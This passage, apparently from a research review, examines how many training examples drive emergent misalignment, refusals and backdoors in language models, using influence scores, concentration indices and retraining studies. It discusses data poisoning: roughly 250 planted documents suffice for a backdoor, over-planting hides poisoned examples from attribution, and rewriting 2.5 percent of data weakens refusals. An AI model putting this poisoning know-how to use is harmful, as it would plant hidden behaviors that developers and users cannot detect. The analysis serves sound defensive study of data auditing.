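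A better ranking might reduce the number of examples that must be deleted, but not to a very small number. A random 295 examples are enough to produce the full effect, so a successful deletion can't leave 295 typical examples in the data.

So a small set of examples is enough to produce this behavior, but removing any one small set doesn't eliminate it. As in the toy case of fifty interchangeable examples, a single index of the scores can't capture both facts. An auditor needs at least two more numbers, one measuring the effect of removing a small set and one measuring the effect of keeping only a small set.

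These results also show that the misalignment can't be divided into separate contributions from each example. Fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned answers by about 40 percentage points. If the examples' effects added up, deleting a random fifth of them would lower the rate by 8 points on average, but it barely changed. Deleting the highest-scoring fifth would also have to lower it by at least 8 points, but lowered it by only 5. The cut-off for counting an answer as misaligned doesn't seem to explain this, because the researchers report similar results with the average grade, which can improve without any answer crossing the cut-off.

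### A gradient, not a small elite

Comparing the top and bottom of a ranking reveals little about the examples in the middle. The dataset might contain a few examples that strongly promote misalignment, a few that reduce it, and thousands that all have about the same effect. To check, Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by score, divided them into ten bins of 590, and trained a separate set of models on each bin.

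The misalignment rate was about 20 points higher for the highest-scoring bin than for a random tenth of the dataset, and about 20 points lower for the lowest-scoring bin. Between these bins, the rate generally fell with the score, though not at every step. The scores therefore separate stronger from weaker examples throughout the dataset.

Paulo and colleagues report no Gini coefficient or top share, but their bins allow a rough estimate of both. Suppose a random tenth gives a misalignment rate of 45 percent, and the ten bins' rates fall in equal steps from 65 to 25 percent. The top bin then has 14 percent of the sum of the rates, compared with 10 percent if all bins were equal, and the Gini coefficient is 0.16. If only the top bin could cause misalignment, the coefficient would be 0.9.

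The 0.16 can't replace a Gini coefficient of the scores because it ignores differences within each bin, and so probably understates how much individual examples differ. It also measures how much misalignment each tenth of the data produces on its own, not how much would disappear without that tenth. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few dozen examples are responsible for the misalignment.

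The highest-scoring examples tend to be flagrantly bad. One is advice to a customer service worker to explain a career break by claiming to have been undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the lowest-scoring examples is advice to an engineer with 14 years of experience to take a beginners' course in Scrum, a method of managing software projects. That is poor advice, but a careless person might give it in good faith.

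Still, an example's flagrancy explains only part of its influence ranking. The researchers had a language model rate the examples for qualities such as wrongness and overconfidence, and the ratings correlated only moderately with influence. Choosing training data by these ratings also changed the misalignment rate less than choosing by influence did.

Models also learned the narrow behavior less well from low-scoring examples. Models trained on the lowest-scoring fifth gave bad career advice slightly less than 80 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent for models trained on the full dataset. The scores may therefore partly measure how effective an example is for training in general.

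### Harmfulness is not the same as influence

An auditor without the resources to compute gradients might delete the examples that look most harmful. Paulo and colleagues tested this with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses. It labeled all 5,900 examples unsafe, so they ranked the examples by its confidence in that label.

Deleting the fifth of examples that WildGuard rated most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate. Deleting the fifth it rated least harmful raised the rate to about 47 percent, compared with almost 55 percent after deleting the fifth with the lowest influence scores. WildGuard did better in the bin experiment, where its ranking also produced a gradient, though mostly a shallower one than influence scores did.

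When half the data is good advice, WildGuard rates a random bad example as more harmful than a random good one 99.98 percent of the time, while EK-FAC gives the bad example the higher score only 92 percent of the time. Yet deleting the top fifth of examples ranked by EK-FAC left the model slightly less misaligned than deleting the top fifth ranked by WildGuard, because the bad examples EK-FAC removed, though fewer, had contributed more to the misalignment.

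### Models disagree about which examples matter

Paulo and colleagues trained models from four families, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on bad advice, and every model became more misaligned. The examples most responsible differed between models.

For a dataset of bad automotive advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and educational advice, some pairs of models had negative correlations. Differences in random seed explain only a little of this disagreement, because two runs of the same model had correlations between 0.75 and 0.85.

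Retraining confirmed the disagreement. OLMo's own scores worked best for choosing which examples to delete from its training data. Other models' scores still helped, but usually produced a smaller gap between deleting the top-ranked and bottom-ranked examples. Models from the same family were not consistently better substitutes than models from other families.

A developer who computes scores on a small model therefore can't assume that the same examples will matter in a larger one. Different examples could rank highest in the two models even if both sets of scores had the same Gini coefficient, because a concentration index doesn't depend on which example has which score.

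### When the harmful data is mixed with harmless data

Most developers have training data in which only some examples are harmful. Kowal and colleagues studied four mixtures that were each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves included insecure code, bad medical advice and incorrect math solutions. Their method, Concept Influence, scores each training example by its effect on a direction inside the model that represents a trait, such as being evil, rather than by its effect on one particular answer.

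Deleting the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait, and scores from Concept Influence worked better for this than scores from ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent of examples could make a model more evil, as graded by a language model, than training on the whole mixture. With insecure code, the score was near 1 percent after training on the whole mixture and roughly ten times as high after training on the selected part.

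Kowal and colleagues take this as evidence that "a small fraction of data points can dominate misalignment". But a top tenth made up mostly of harmful examples should produce more misalignment than the full mixture even if all harmful examples are equally influential, because half of the full mixture is harmless. A fairer comparison would be a random sample of the same size from the harmful half. In the career-advice experiments, where all the data was harmful, a random 5 percent also did slightly better than the full dataset. Kowal and colleagues do find that some harmful examples have more influence than others, but their main text reports only rankings, correlations and retraining results, not how much of the total effect comes from a given fraction of the examples.

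In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee show how much the harmless data matters. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then tried several methods of choosing which half to delete. These included a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity) and a language model that judged each example.

| Method of choosing 6,000 examples to delete | Harmful examples left | Misaligned answers |
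|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Similarity of internal activity | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 0.0% |

The method based on internal activity left more of the harmful examples in the training data than EK-FAC did, but the resulting model was half as misaligned. With 800 answers per model, the difference is too large to be explained by chance in sampling the answers, though variation between training runs might explain it. If the difference is real, it fits the finding that some harmful examples contribute much more to misalignment than others.

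The 1,417 harmful examples that the probe missed had little effect when mixed with 4,583 harmless ones. Paulo and colleagues got the full effect with 295 harmful examples and no harmless ones. The experiments used different datasets, so the counts aren't strictly comparable, but harmless data evidently raises the number of harmful examples needed. Researchers who report a retention count therefore have to say what else the model trained on.

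Kowal and colleagues also tried their methods on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2 to 3 percent are toxic. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on all the English conversations raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on just the 5 percent that a simple filter ranked as safest also gave a benchmark score of 67, but an evil score of 0.8. A model appears to need only a small part of the relevant data to learn to hold a conversation, as it does to become emergently misaligned.

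### Looking for the origins of misalignment on the web

A few hundred bad answers may be enough to cause emergent misalignment because the model has already learned how villains talk. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which kinds of pretraining text might have taught the model this.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into many features that people can often interpret. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice strengthened features associated with sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. Some of these features could cause misalignment directly. When the researchers artificially strengthened one of them in an aligned Gemma 3 27B model, 62 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after harmful fine-tuning.

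Vetter and colleagues then ranked one million web documents by how strongly each activated 23 such features. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and cynical opinion pieces. Each feature's activation fell 3- to 15-fold from the top 1,000 documents to the top 30,000.

They give no concentration index, but we can estimate a range from those factors. If activation followed a power law between ranks 1,000 and 30,000, a drop by a factor of 3 would imply an exponent *k* of about 3.1, and a drop by a factor of 15 would imply about 1.3. The earlier formula for power-law tails then gives Gini coefficients of 0.19 and 0.66. Two points can't show that a power law applies, so we can conclude only that some features are much more selective than others.

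Even an exact Gini coefficient of the activations would not measure influence, because a document can activate a feature strongly without having helped to create it. Also, the developers of the four models have not published their pretraining data, so the researchers had to search a similar public corpus, and they don't know whether the documents they found were in the models' training data.

Fine-tuning on the documents gives some evidence of a causal link. Training on a feature's top 1,000 documents strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases, but it didn't reliably produce misalignment. After the researchers cleaned up the documents and turned them into answers to suitable questions, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6 percent, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32 percent of the time.

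Question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same documents worked better, producing misalignment rates of up to 10.8 percent with only 5 percent of answers incoherent. In Gemma 3 27B, the highest rate was 10.4 percent, compared with 4.0 percent for pairs based on random documents under the same training settings. So the content of the top documents contributed, but a thousand of them in their original form weren't enough. An auditor who ranks examples only by topic could miss this, because text on the same topic had quite different effects depending on how it was written.

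### Refusals are easier to filter than most behaviors

For refusals, the published concentration figures are of little use, since those for the safety dataset SafeRLHF are inconsistent. Retraining gives better evidence.

Rosser and Lee took a version of OLMo 3 7B from before its chat training and fine-tuned it on 25,000 examples sampled from the data its developers use for that stage. They chose seven behaviors that became more common after fine-tuning. For each behavior, they ranked the examples with several attribution methods, deleted the top 10 or 25 percent, and retrained the model. They compared the result with a model retrained after deleting the same number of random examples.

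Targeted deletion did little more than random deletion for most of the behaviors, including bold formatting, politically liberal answers and presenting both sides of an issue. It failed most clearly with telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2 percent of the training documents contain wording like this, yet deleting the top 10 percent did not make the model say it less often.

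Refusing harmful requests was the main exception. Deleting the documents that a probe or a language-model judge ranked highest reduced refusals more than deleting random documents did.

In a second experiment, which tested retention, Rosser and Lee trained the same starting model on coding problems alone. The other behaviors still appeared, some of them less strongly, but refusals did not increase. When they added the top quarter of the documents for refusal, refusals returned. The same group of documents therefore mattered in both tests in this model, which is very different from the result for emergent misalignment.

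Rosser and Lee suggest that fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse, whereas the model had already learned most of the other behaviors from assistant-like text in earlier training, and fine-tuning only brings them out. Starting the model's reasoning with "Okay" made it behave more like an assistant and made most of the behaviors more common even before fine-tuning, but it did not increase refusals. The explanation remains tentative, partly because fine-tuning also seemed to teach the model to validate feelings, yet deleting examples failed for that behavior.

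The experiments show that refusal depends on an identifiable part of the data, but not that it depends on a few examples. That part could be large and evenly weighted, since the top 10 percent contains 2,500 documents and the top quarter contains 6,250. Rosser and Lee ranked documents and retrained models but did not publish a Gini coefficient or top share for the scores.

### Deleting examples compared with rewriting them

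A smaller deletion had no clear effect on refusals. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to choose 2.5 percent of the fine-tuning data for another open model, OLMo 2 7B. They then deleted those examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions but rewrote the answers to either encourage or oppose refusal.

They evaluated each retrained model on several safety benchmarks. The table gives each model's average score on five of them, which test responses to harmful requests. A higher score means a safer model, and the original model's average is 0.81.

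| Change to 2.5 percent of the data | Highest-scoring examples | Lowest-scoring examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Double the weight | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Rewrite to oppose refusal | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Deleting the examples ranked as supporting refusal most did slightly *less* damage than deleting random ones, so differences of this size are probably noise. Rosser and Lee deleted a fraction four to ten times as large and got their best results with other ranking methods, which may explain why they saw an effect. The two studies suggest that refusals persist after a few percent of the data is deleted, but not always after a tenth or a quarter is. This comparison is loose because the models and datasets differ.

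Rewriting examples had much larger effects than deleting them. Rewriting random examples to oppose refusal lowered the average from 0.81 to 0.55, and rewriting the highest-scoring examples lowered it to 0.46. The random rewrites, which required no attribution, therefore achieved nearly three quarters of the larger fall. An attacker who can replace 2.5 percent of the data can substantially weaken refusal without knowing which examples matter, even though deleting the same 2.5 percent would have almost no effect. In the datamodel experiments, changing labels also flipped image classifiers' predictions more easily than deleting images did.

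Luo and colleagues found the same contrast for abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Across four models, deleting or upweighting examples had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Larger weight changes did not produce a consistent pattern either.

Rewriting answers as refusals worked consistently. In the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 35 percent to 39 percent when the researchers rewrote random examples, and to 43 percent when they rewrote the examples that most supported abstention. EK-FAC also chose better examples to rewrite than several other methods, including TRAK and gradient cosine similarity.

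The scores thus help show which examples would matter if their content changed, but they poorly predict the effect of deleting examples. This is a problem for a concentration index, which is usually read as the share of the behavior that would disappear if the top examples were removed. Luo and colleagues use the scores only to select the top and bottom of the ranking and do not report how unequal the scores are.

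Despite its gains, rewriting the highest-scoring examples to encourage refusal also lowered the model's score from 0.52 to 0.25 on XSTest, which checks whether models answer harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### Scoring individual refusal examples

Habibi and colleagues examine individual refusal examples in the most detail, using 200 training pairs, half of them refusals and half helpful answers. They first fit a regression that predicts the log-probability of "I can't" from 75 features inside the model. They then score each pair by how far one training step on it pushes the regression's coefficients in the direction they already point.

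A high score therefore means that a pair reinforces the model's existing pattern of refusing some requests and answering others, including any mistakes in that pattern. It doesn't necessarily mean that the pair makes the model refuse more. A Gini coefficient of these scores would measure how unevenly the pairs reinforce the pattern, not how unevenly they contribute to refusal. The paper's main text examines rankings and individual features but doesn't report this coefficient.

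The rankings were fairly stable when Habibi and colleagues changed the harmful prompts used to fit the regression. Their reported overlap implies that two lists of the top 50 pairs shared 40. But the scores barely distinguished refusals from helpful answers unless the prompts included harmless ones. The rankings were also less stable with 2,000 prompts than with several thousand, so which examples rank highest depends on the test set.

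Fine-tuning on all 200 pairs raised the model's refusals from 74 to 97 of 100 harmful requests in a test set. The precision figures imply that refusals of harmless requests also rose, from about 4 in 100 to about 38. When the researchers removed pairs that seemed to affect the wrong features, these false refusals fell to about 28 in 100, and the model still refused 96 of the harmful requests.

This is limited evidence that certain examples cause over-refusal, because the researchers did not test removing random pairs for comparison and trained only one model in each condition. The removals also changed the balance between refusals and helpful answers, which could have reduced false refusals no matter which pairs they chose.

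### How few safety examples are enough?

Habibi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bianchi and others (2024), in which small amounts of safety data substantially changed how often models refused and also made them refuse some harmless requests.

The smallest number of examples found so far to drive refusals is one. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) took chat models that refused harmful requests and broke this behavior by fine-tuning them on 100 harmful questions and answers. They then trained each model for ten passes on a single example, in which a user asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant declines.

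| Model | Harmful requests answered at first | After harmful fine-tuning | After one refusal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair barely affected the models' scores on tests of general knowledge and of tasks such as writing database queries. But those tests contain few requests that sound dangerous, so they would be a poor measure of over-refusal. The researchers used ten examples for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 because the company's fine-tuning service doesn't accept fewer.

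Zhang and colleagues explain the result by noting that the gradients from safety examples lie mostly along a few directions, which are nearly opposite to the directions in which harmful fine-tuning moves the model. One well-chosen example can therefore undo much of the damage. They used an optimization procedure to pick the example from 256 candidates, searching for one that would restore the original model's responses to harmful requests.

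This experiment shows that one example can restore refusals, but not that one example can teach a model to refuse from scratch. Each model ended up slightly safer than it had been originally, and the differences between models remained. For instance, Mistral answered more harmful requests than any other model both at the start and at the end. If the example had taught refusal from scratch, we would have less reason to expect each model to return to roughly its own earlier level. More likely, harmful fine-tuning had suppressed refusals without erasing what the models had learned.

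Refusals can also disappear after very little training. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that training on ten harmful examples for five passes could compromise an aligned GPT model for less than 20 cents. A developer might therefore find that deleting any small set of training examples doesn't weaken a refusal, even though training on ten new ones could remove it.

The content of safety examples can matter in the same way at different dataset sizes. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training on refusal statements, on explanations of the reasons for refusing, and on both. With 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples, the models trained only on explanations wrongly refused the fewest harmless requests. The smallest set had 256 examples, so the results don't show how few would be enough.

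Rosser and Lee came closer to installing refusals from scratch, because their coding-only model had not become more likely to refuse. They brought refusals back with about 6,250 added documents but did not look for the smallest number that would work. To find it, a researcher would have to start from that model, add randomly chosen refusal examples in increasing numbers, and hold the total amount of training constant. Repeating the experiment with the highest-scoring examples would show how much choosing examples by score reduces the number needed.

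## How many training examples does a backdoor rest on?

Backdoors make it easier to check whether a concentration index is right, because the experimenter knows in advance which examples are responsible. Nobody knows this for refusals or emergent misalignment. Someone who plants 250 documents in a corpus can list them, and can train the same model without them to confirm that the behavior disappears. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* reports that three models obeyed the trigger more than 99 percent of the time when fine-tuned on data with planted examples, and never when fine-tuned on clean data.

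The number of planted examples is the target for the index, which is an effective number of examples. If the clean examples contribute nothing, the index can't exceed the target, and it equals the target if all the planted examples contribute equally. An index far from the target reflects something else, such as noise in the scores.

### Counts and percentages

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of planted documents matters much more than the percentage of the training data that an attacker controls, which is how researchers used to describe these attacks. They pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

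At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor and 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model but 0.00016 percent for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages after a trigger. The model did so on more than 80 percent of triggered prompts once the dataset included somewhere between 50 and 90 planted examples, whether it had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

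The requirement is only nearly constant. For another model, Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers searched for a simple formula that would predict the success rate from the number of planted examples, *b*, and the size of the dataset, *n*. They arrived at

$$A(b, n) = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\,b}}.$$

To hold the backdoor's success rate fixed, the number of planted examples, *b*, has to grow roughly like the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*, the number of training examples. By this formula, going from 1,000 training examples to 100,000 requires only three or four more planted examples. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact figure isn't reliable.

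The count also varies widely between behaviors and training settings. With 1,000 training examples in total, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 to 90 planted examples, depending on the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor in a tool-using agent across 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 planted examples produced a working backdoor, whatever the amount of clean data, and success became common from about 1,000. Anthropic, which took part in the 2025 study, describes the study's result as one about simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviors.

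A theoretical result also suggests that the share of planted data matters a little. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyze a classifier simple enough to solve exactly. If the planted share falls a hundredfold, the trigger must be ten times as strong to have the same effect on a model with fixed internal features, but only about three times as strong if the model learns its features from the data, as modern networks do.

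### When the percentage does matter

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, studied planted data that gives a model a favorable view of some person, country or religion. In a companion post, *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, they report that the effect depends on the percentage of training examples that are planted. Training on 2,000 planted and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 planted and 6,000 clean ones.

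This comparison alone can't separate the two explanations. If 1,500 planted examples were enough for the full effect, both datasets would have enough and would also give equal results. Telling the explanations apart requires holding the number of planted examples fixed while adding clean data.

A reader's comment on the post gives a plausible reason why backdoors triggered by a rare phrase would differ from planted opinions. Clean text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so training on it doesn't teach the model to unlearn its response to that phrase. But ordinary text about a politician or a country does counteract a planted opinion, and the effect grows with the amount of such text.

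Opinions also seem to shift gradually as the amount of planted text increases. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), a 65-million-parameter model chose the favored answer 3 percentage points more often than a clean model when planted text made up 0.001 percent of its tokens. The gap grew to 9.5 points at 0.01 percent and 18.6 points at 0.1 percent, so a hundredfold increase in planted text increased the effect about sixfold. In a corpus of fixed size, the number of planted examples and their share of the data rise together, so we can't tell from these figures which one matters.

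### What a fixed count does to the indices

Suppose *m* planted examples share all the influence equally and the other *n* − *m* have none. The effective number is then *m*, and the Gini coefficient equals the share of zeros, as it always does when the non-zero scores are equal:

$$G = 1 - \frac{m}{n}.$$

The table applies this to the counts from Souly and colleagues. For fine-tuning, it uses 70 planted examples, the midpoint of the 50 to 90 range. For pretraining, it assumes every document is 1,680 tokens long, the average for planted documents.

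| Training data | Planted | Total examples | Gini coefficient | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tuning set | 70 | 1,000 | 0.93 | 70 |
| Medium fine-tuning set | 70 | 10,000 | 0.993 | 70 |
| Large fine-tuning set | 70 | 100,000 | 0.9993 | 70 |
| Corpus for 600-million-parameter model | 250 | 7.1 million | 0.999965 | 250 |
| Corpus for 13-billion-parameter model | 250 | 155 million | 0.999998 | 250 |

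The Gini coefficient approaches 1 as the dataset grows, even though the attacker's task hardly changes. For both pretraining corpora, it rounds to 1.000. The effective number of examples stays at the number the backdoor depends on, which is what matters to an attacker.

If a backdoor needed a fixed percentage of the training data instead of a fixed count, the Gini coefficient would stay constant as the dataset grew, and the effective number would rise. For example, if the planted examples contribute equally, Draganov and colleagues' two datasets both have a Gini coefficient of 0.60, while the effective number doubles from 2,000 to 4,000. The effective number therefore suits planted behaviors that need a fixed count of examples, and the Gini coefficient suits those that need a fixed percentage.

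The steady effective number also depends on the clean examples scoring exactly zero. If each of the 250 planted documents scored 1 and each clean document scored 0.0001, the clean documents would make up 74 percent of the total score in the smaller corpus, and the effective number would be about 3,700 instead of 250. In the larger corpus, the effective number would be nearly a million.

### Planting more than necessary

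If an attacker plants 500 documents when 250 would be enough, each document's leave-one-out score is practically zero because the other 499 are enough to cause the behavior, even though deleting all 500 would end it.

The formula for Llama 3.1 8B shows roughly how quickly the scores vanish. The next table uses a dataset of 10,000 examples and gives the falls in percentage points.

| Planted examples | Success rate | Fall after deleting one | That fall times the number planted | Fall after deleting all |
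|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55% | 3.9 | 78 | 55 |
| 40 | 84% | 0.3 | 12 | 84 |
| 80 | 86% | 0.0007 | 0.06 | 86 |

Increasing the planted examples from 40 to 80 raises the backdoor's success rate by only 2 points but divides each example's score by about 400. With 80 examples, the individual scores add up to less than a thousandth of the effect of deleting the whole group. With 20, they add up to more than the whole effect, because the success rate is still rising steeply with each added example.

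If the planted examples have equal scores that shrink together, each still has a share of 1/*m*, so in principle the effective number remains correct. In practice it doesn't, because redundancy shrinks the planted scores but not the noise in the clean ones. A researcher could not measure a difference of 0.0007 points by retraining, since two runs on identical data differ by far more than that. An attacker who plants extra examples therefore makes the backdoor more reliable but makes each planted example look less important.

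Scoring the planted examples as a group would solve the problem, but an investigator has to identify the group first.

### Can attribution find the planted examples?

Influence scores change from one training run to the next. To account for this, *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) defines an example's influence by how easily one could distinguish runs that include it from runs that don't, given the variation between runs. It estimates this from a single run by comparing gradients from many points during training.

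To test it, they took LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instruction examples, added 50 responses with a negative slant on Joe Biden and 50 on abortion, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the combined data. The highest-scoring fifth of the data contained more than 60 percent of the planted Biden examples. LESS, an older gradient method, found 44 percent, and a random fifth would contain about 20 percent. The scores also varied 64 percent less across three runs than those of LESS.

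An investigator would still have to read a little over 200 examples to find about 30 of the 50. Such scores can help narrow a search, but an index computed from them is unlikely to be near 50.

The planted examples were much harder to recover in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, where 250 of 5,000 examples contained a backdoor trigger. Across three models and seven gradient-based methods, 4 to 8 percent of the 250 highest-scoring examples were planted, compared with 5 percent expected by chance. LESS did far better when the planted examples were openly harmful answers, which made up at least 90 percent of its ten highest-scoring examples.

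RepT, the paper's proposed method, compares examples using the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt and the gradient of that activity at the start of the response. Over 99 percent of the 250 training examples it ranked highest were planted. This is weaker evidence about influence than it seems, because every planted prompt contains the same trigger as the test prompt. A method could find them all by matching on that resemblance, whether or not they caused the behavior, and a text search for the trigger would do equally well.

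A method can rank the examples perfectly and still give a badly wrong index of concentration. RepT's scores are cosine similarities, which can't exceed 1. Suppose every planted example scored 0.9 and every clean one 0.3. The ranking would have no errors, but the planted examples would hold only 14 percent of the total score. The Gini coefficient would be 0.09 instead of 0.95, and the effective number about 4,300 instead of 250. Papers on attribution usually report only how well a method ranks planted examples, so a good result doesn't mean that its scores can be used to measure concentration.

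In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied a case without a trigger. They took two models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, and scored 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by how well their gradients aligned with those of the misaligned answers. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one scored higher 60 percent of the time for a Qwen model and 87 percent for a Mistral model, where chance is 50. The secure examples were not in either model's fine-tuning data, so the test shows that gradients can separate two kinds of code, but not that they can identify which examples within one dataset caused the misalignment.

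All these tests are also far easier than searching a pretraining corpus. About one example in 20 carried the trigger in the RepT experiment, compared with one document in 620,000 in the largest corpus of Souly and colleagues. In that corpus, a method that wrongly flagged only one clean document in 10,000 would flag about 15,000 clean documents and at most 250 planted ones. The number of planted documents needed for a backdoor barely grows with the corpus, so the ratio of false flags to planted documents rises as corpora get larger.

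### When clean data completes the backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which the backdoor doesn't form without clean data. In the cases discussed so far, clean data at most dilutes the planted examples.

In the researchers' main experiment, the planted behavior was to answer in German when the prompt contained a certain name. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 5,000 planted examples never showed this behavior. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same task, without the name, the model answered in German on 72 percent of prompts with the name and on none without it. Training on the planted examples alone for the same number of steps had no effect, so longer training doesn't explain the result. Using twenty times as many planted examples without clean data raised the rate to at most 4 percent.

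Clarke and colleagues also varied the share of planted examples while keeping the total at 30,000. The rate was zero with no planted examples, reached 59 percent when they made up 30 percent of the data, and was zero again when they made up all of it.

The clean data has to resemble the planted data. General instruction examples had no effect in the German experiment. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, adding 9,000 clean images of the digits used in the planted examples raised the backdoor's success on other digits from 10 to 61 percent. Adding 9,000 clean images of those other digits lowered it to 6 percent.

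The number of planted examples still matters. With 100,000 clean examples, the Qwen model needed about 500 planted ones to learn the behavior. A smaller Gemma model learned it from about 50,000 planted examples with no clean data.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples resolve an ambiguity. In the planted data, the name and the task always occur together, so the model can link the behavior to either, and training favors the task. Clean examples show the task without the behavior, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Their simple regression model puts the strength of the backdoor at

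$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of planted and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists linking the behavior to the task and to the name. For illustration, the researchers set them to 50 and 1,500.

Differentiating the formula also gives influence scores, which are proportional to $1/n_p^2$ for each planted example and $q/(a + q\,n_c)^2$ for each clean example. Here are the results for 5,000 planted examples and perfectly matched clean data.

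| Clean examples | Strength of backdoor | Planted examples' share of total influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 18% |
| 5,000 | 0.63 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 95% |

With 1,000 clean examples, each clean example has about 23 times the influence of a planted one, so an auditor who started at the top of the ranking would be reading harmless data. With 100,000, the clean examples are so redundant that their individual scores are close to zero. The planted examples then seem to account for nearly all of the backdoor's strength, although deleting all the clean ones would reduce that strength to 0.03.

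This undermines the idea that a fixed set of examples is responsible. In the German experiment, removing the planted examples lowers the rate from 72 percent to zero, and so does removing the clean ones. If we credit each group with the drop caused by removing it, the credit adds up to 144 percentage points for a 72-point effect.

One could give all the credit to the planted examples because an attacker put them there. The Gini coefficient is then 0.95 and the effective number 5,000. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each group's contribution over every order in which the groups could be added, instead gives each group half the credit. If each half is spread evenly within its group, the Gini coefficient is 0.45 and the effective number about 19,000. These figures come from different conventions for dividing a joint effect, so no further experiment could decide between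 them.

Souly and colleagues always trained on plenty of clean text, so their near-constant counts don't show whether 250 documents would be enough without it. Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. When they fine-tuned their language-switching models on 100 examples of German questions answered in English, the backdoor's success rate fell below 30 percent.

The retention test can mislead an auditor. Suppose an attribution method correctly identified all 5,000 planted examples in the German experiment. A careful auditor might then train a model on only those examples to confirm the finding, see no German, and wrongly conclude that they weren't responsible. Deleting them from the full dataset and retraining would have shown that they were.

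## How much of the measured skew comes from the way it is measured?

Attribution scores contain estimation error, which would make them unequal even if every training example had the same true influence. A Gini coefficient or top share therefore means little until we know what value noise alone would give.

### What pure noise looks like

Suppose no training example affects a refusal, and every score is an independent draw from the same bell curve centered on zero. Take absolute values and call their mean *m*. For any two numbers *a* and *b*,

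$$\max(|a|, |b|) = \tfrac12\big(|a+b| + |a-b|\big).$$

If *a* and *b* are independent draws, their sum and their difference both follow bell curves √2 times as wide as the original. The larger of the two absolute values therefore averages √2 *m*. The gap between two numbers is twice the larger one minus their sum, and the Gini coefficient is the average gap divided by twice the mean, so

$$G = \frac{2\sqrt2\,m - 2m}{2m} = \sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.41.$$

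On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, scores above a cut-off *c* make up a fraction $e^{-c^2/2}$ of the sum of all positive scores. The top 1 percent of positive scores begins at *c* = 2.58 and makes up 3.6 percent of that sum.

Grosse and colleagues reported shares of 12 to 52 percent for the top 1 percent of all sequences, rather than the top 1 percent of those with positive scores. If the scores were normally distributed noise centered on zero, half would be negative, so the top 1 percent of all scores would be the top 2 percent of the positive ones. Those scores would start at 2.33 standard deviations above zero and make up 6.7 percent of the positive total. The lowest published share is less than twice that.

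Even 6.7 percent may be too low a baseline, because sequences with larger gradients probably have larger errors. If a tenth of the sequences had errors five times as large as the rest, the top 1 percent would hold about 16 percent of the positive total even if no sequence had any real influence. A share of 12 percent is therefore weak evidence of concentration on its own. Noise could produce a share of 52 percent only if the errors were far more uneven, for instance if 1 percent of the sequences had errors about 100 times as large as the others.

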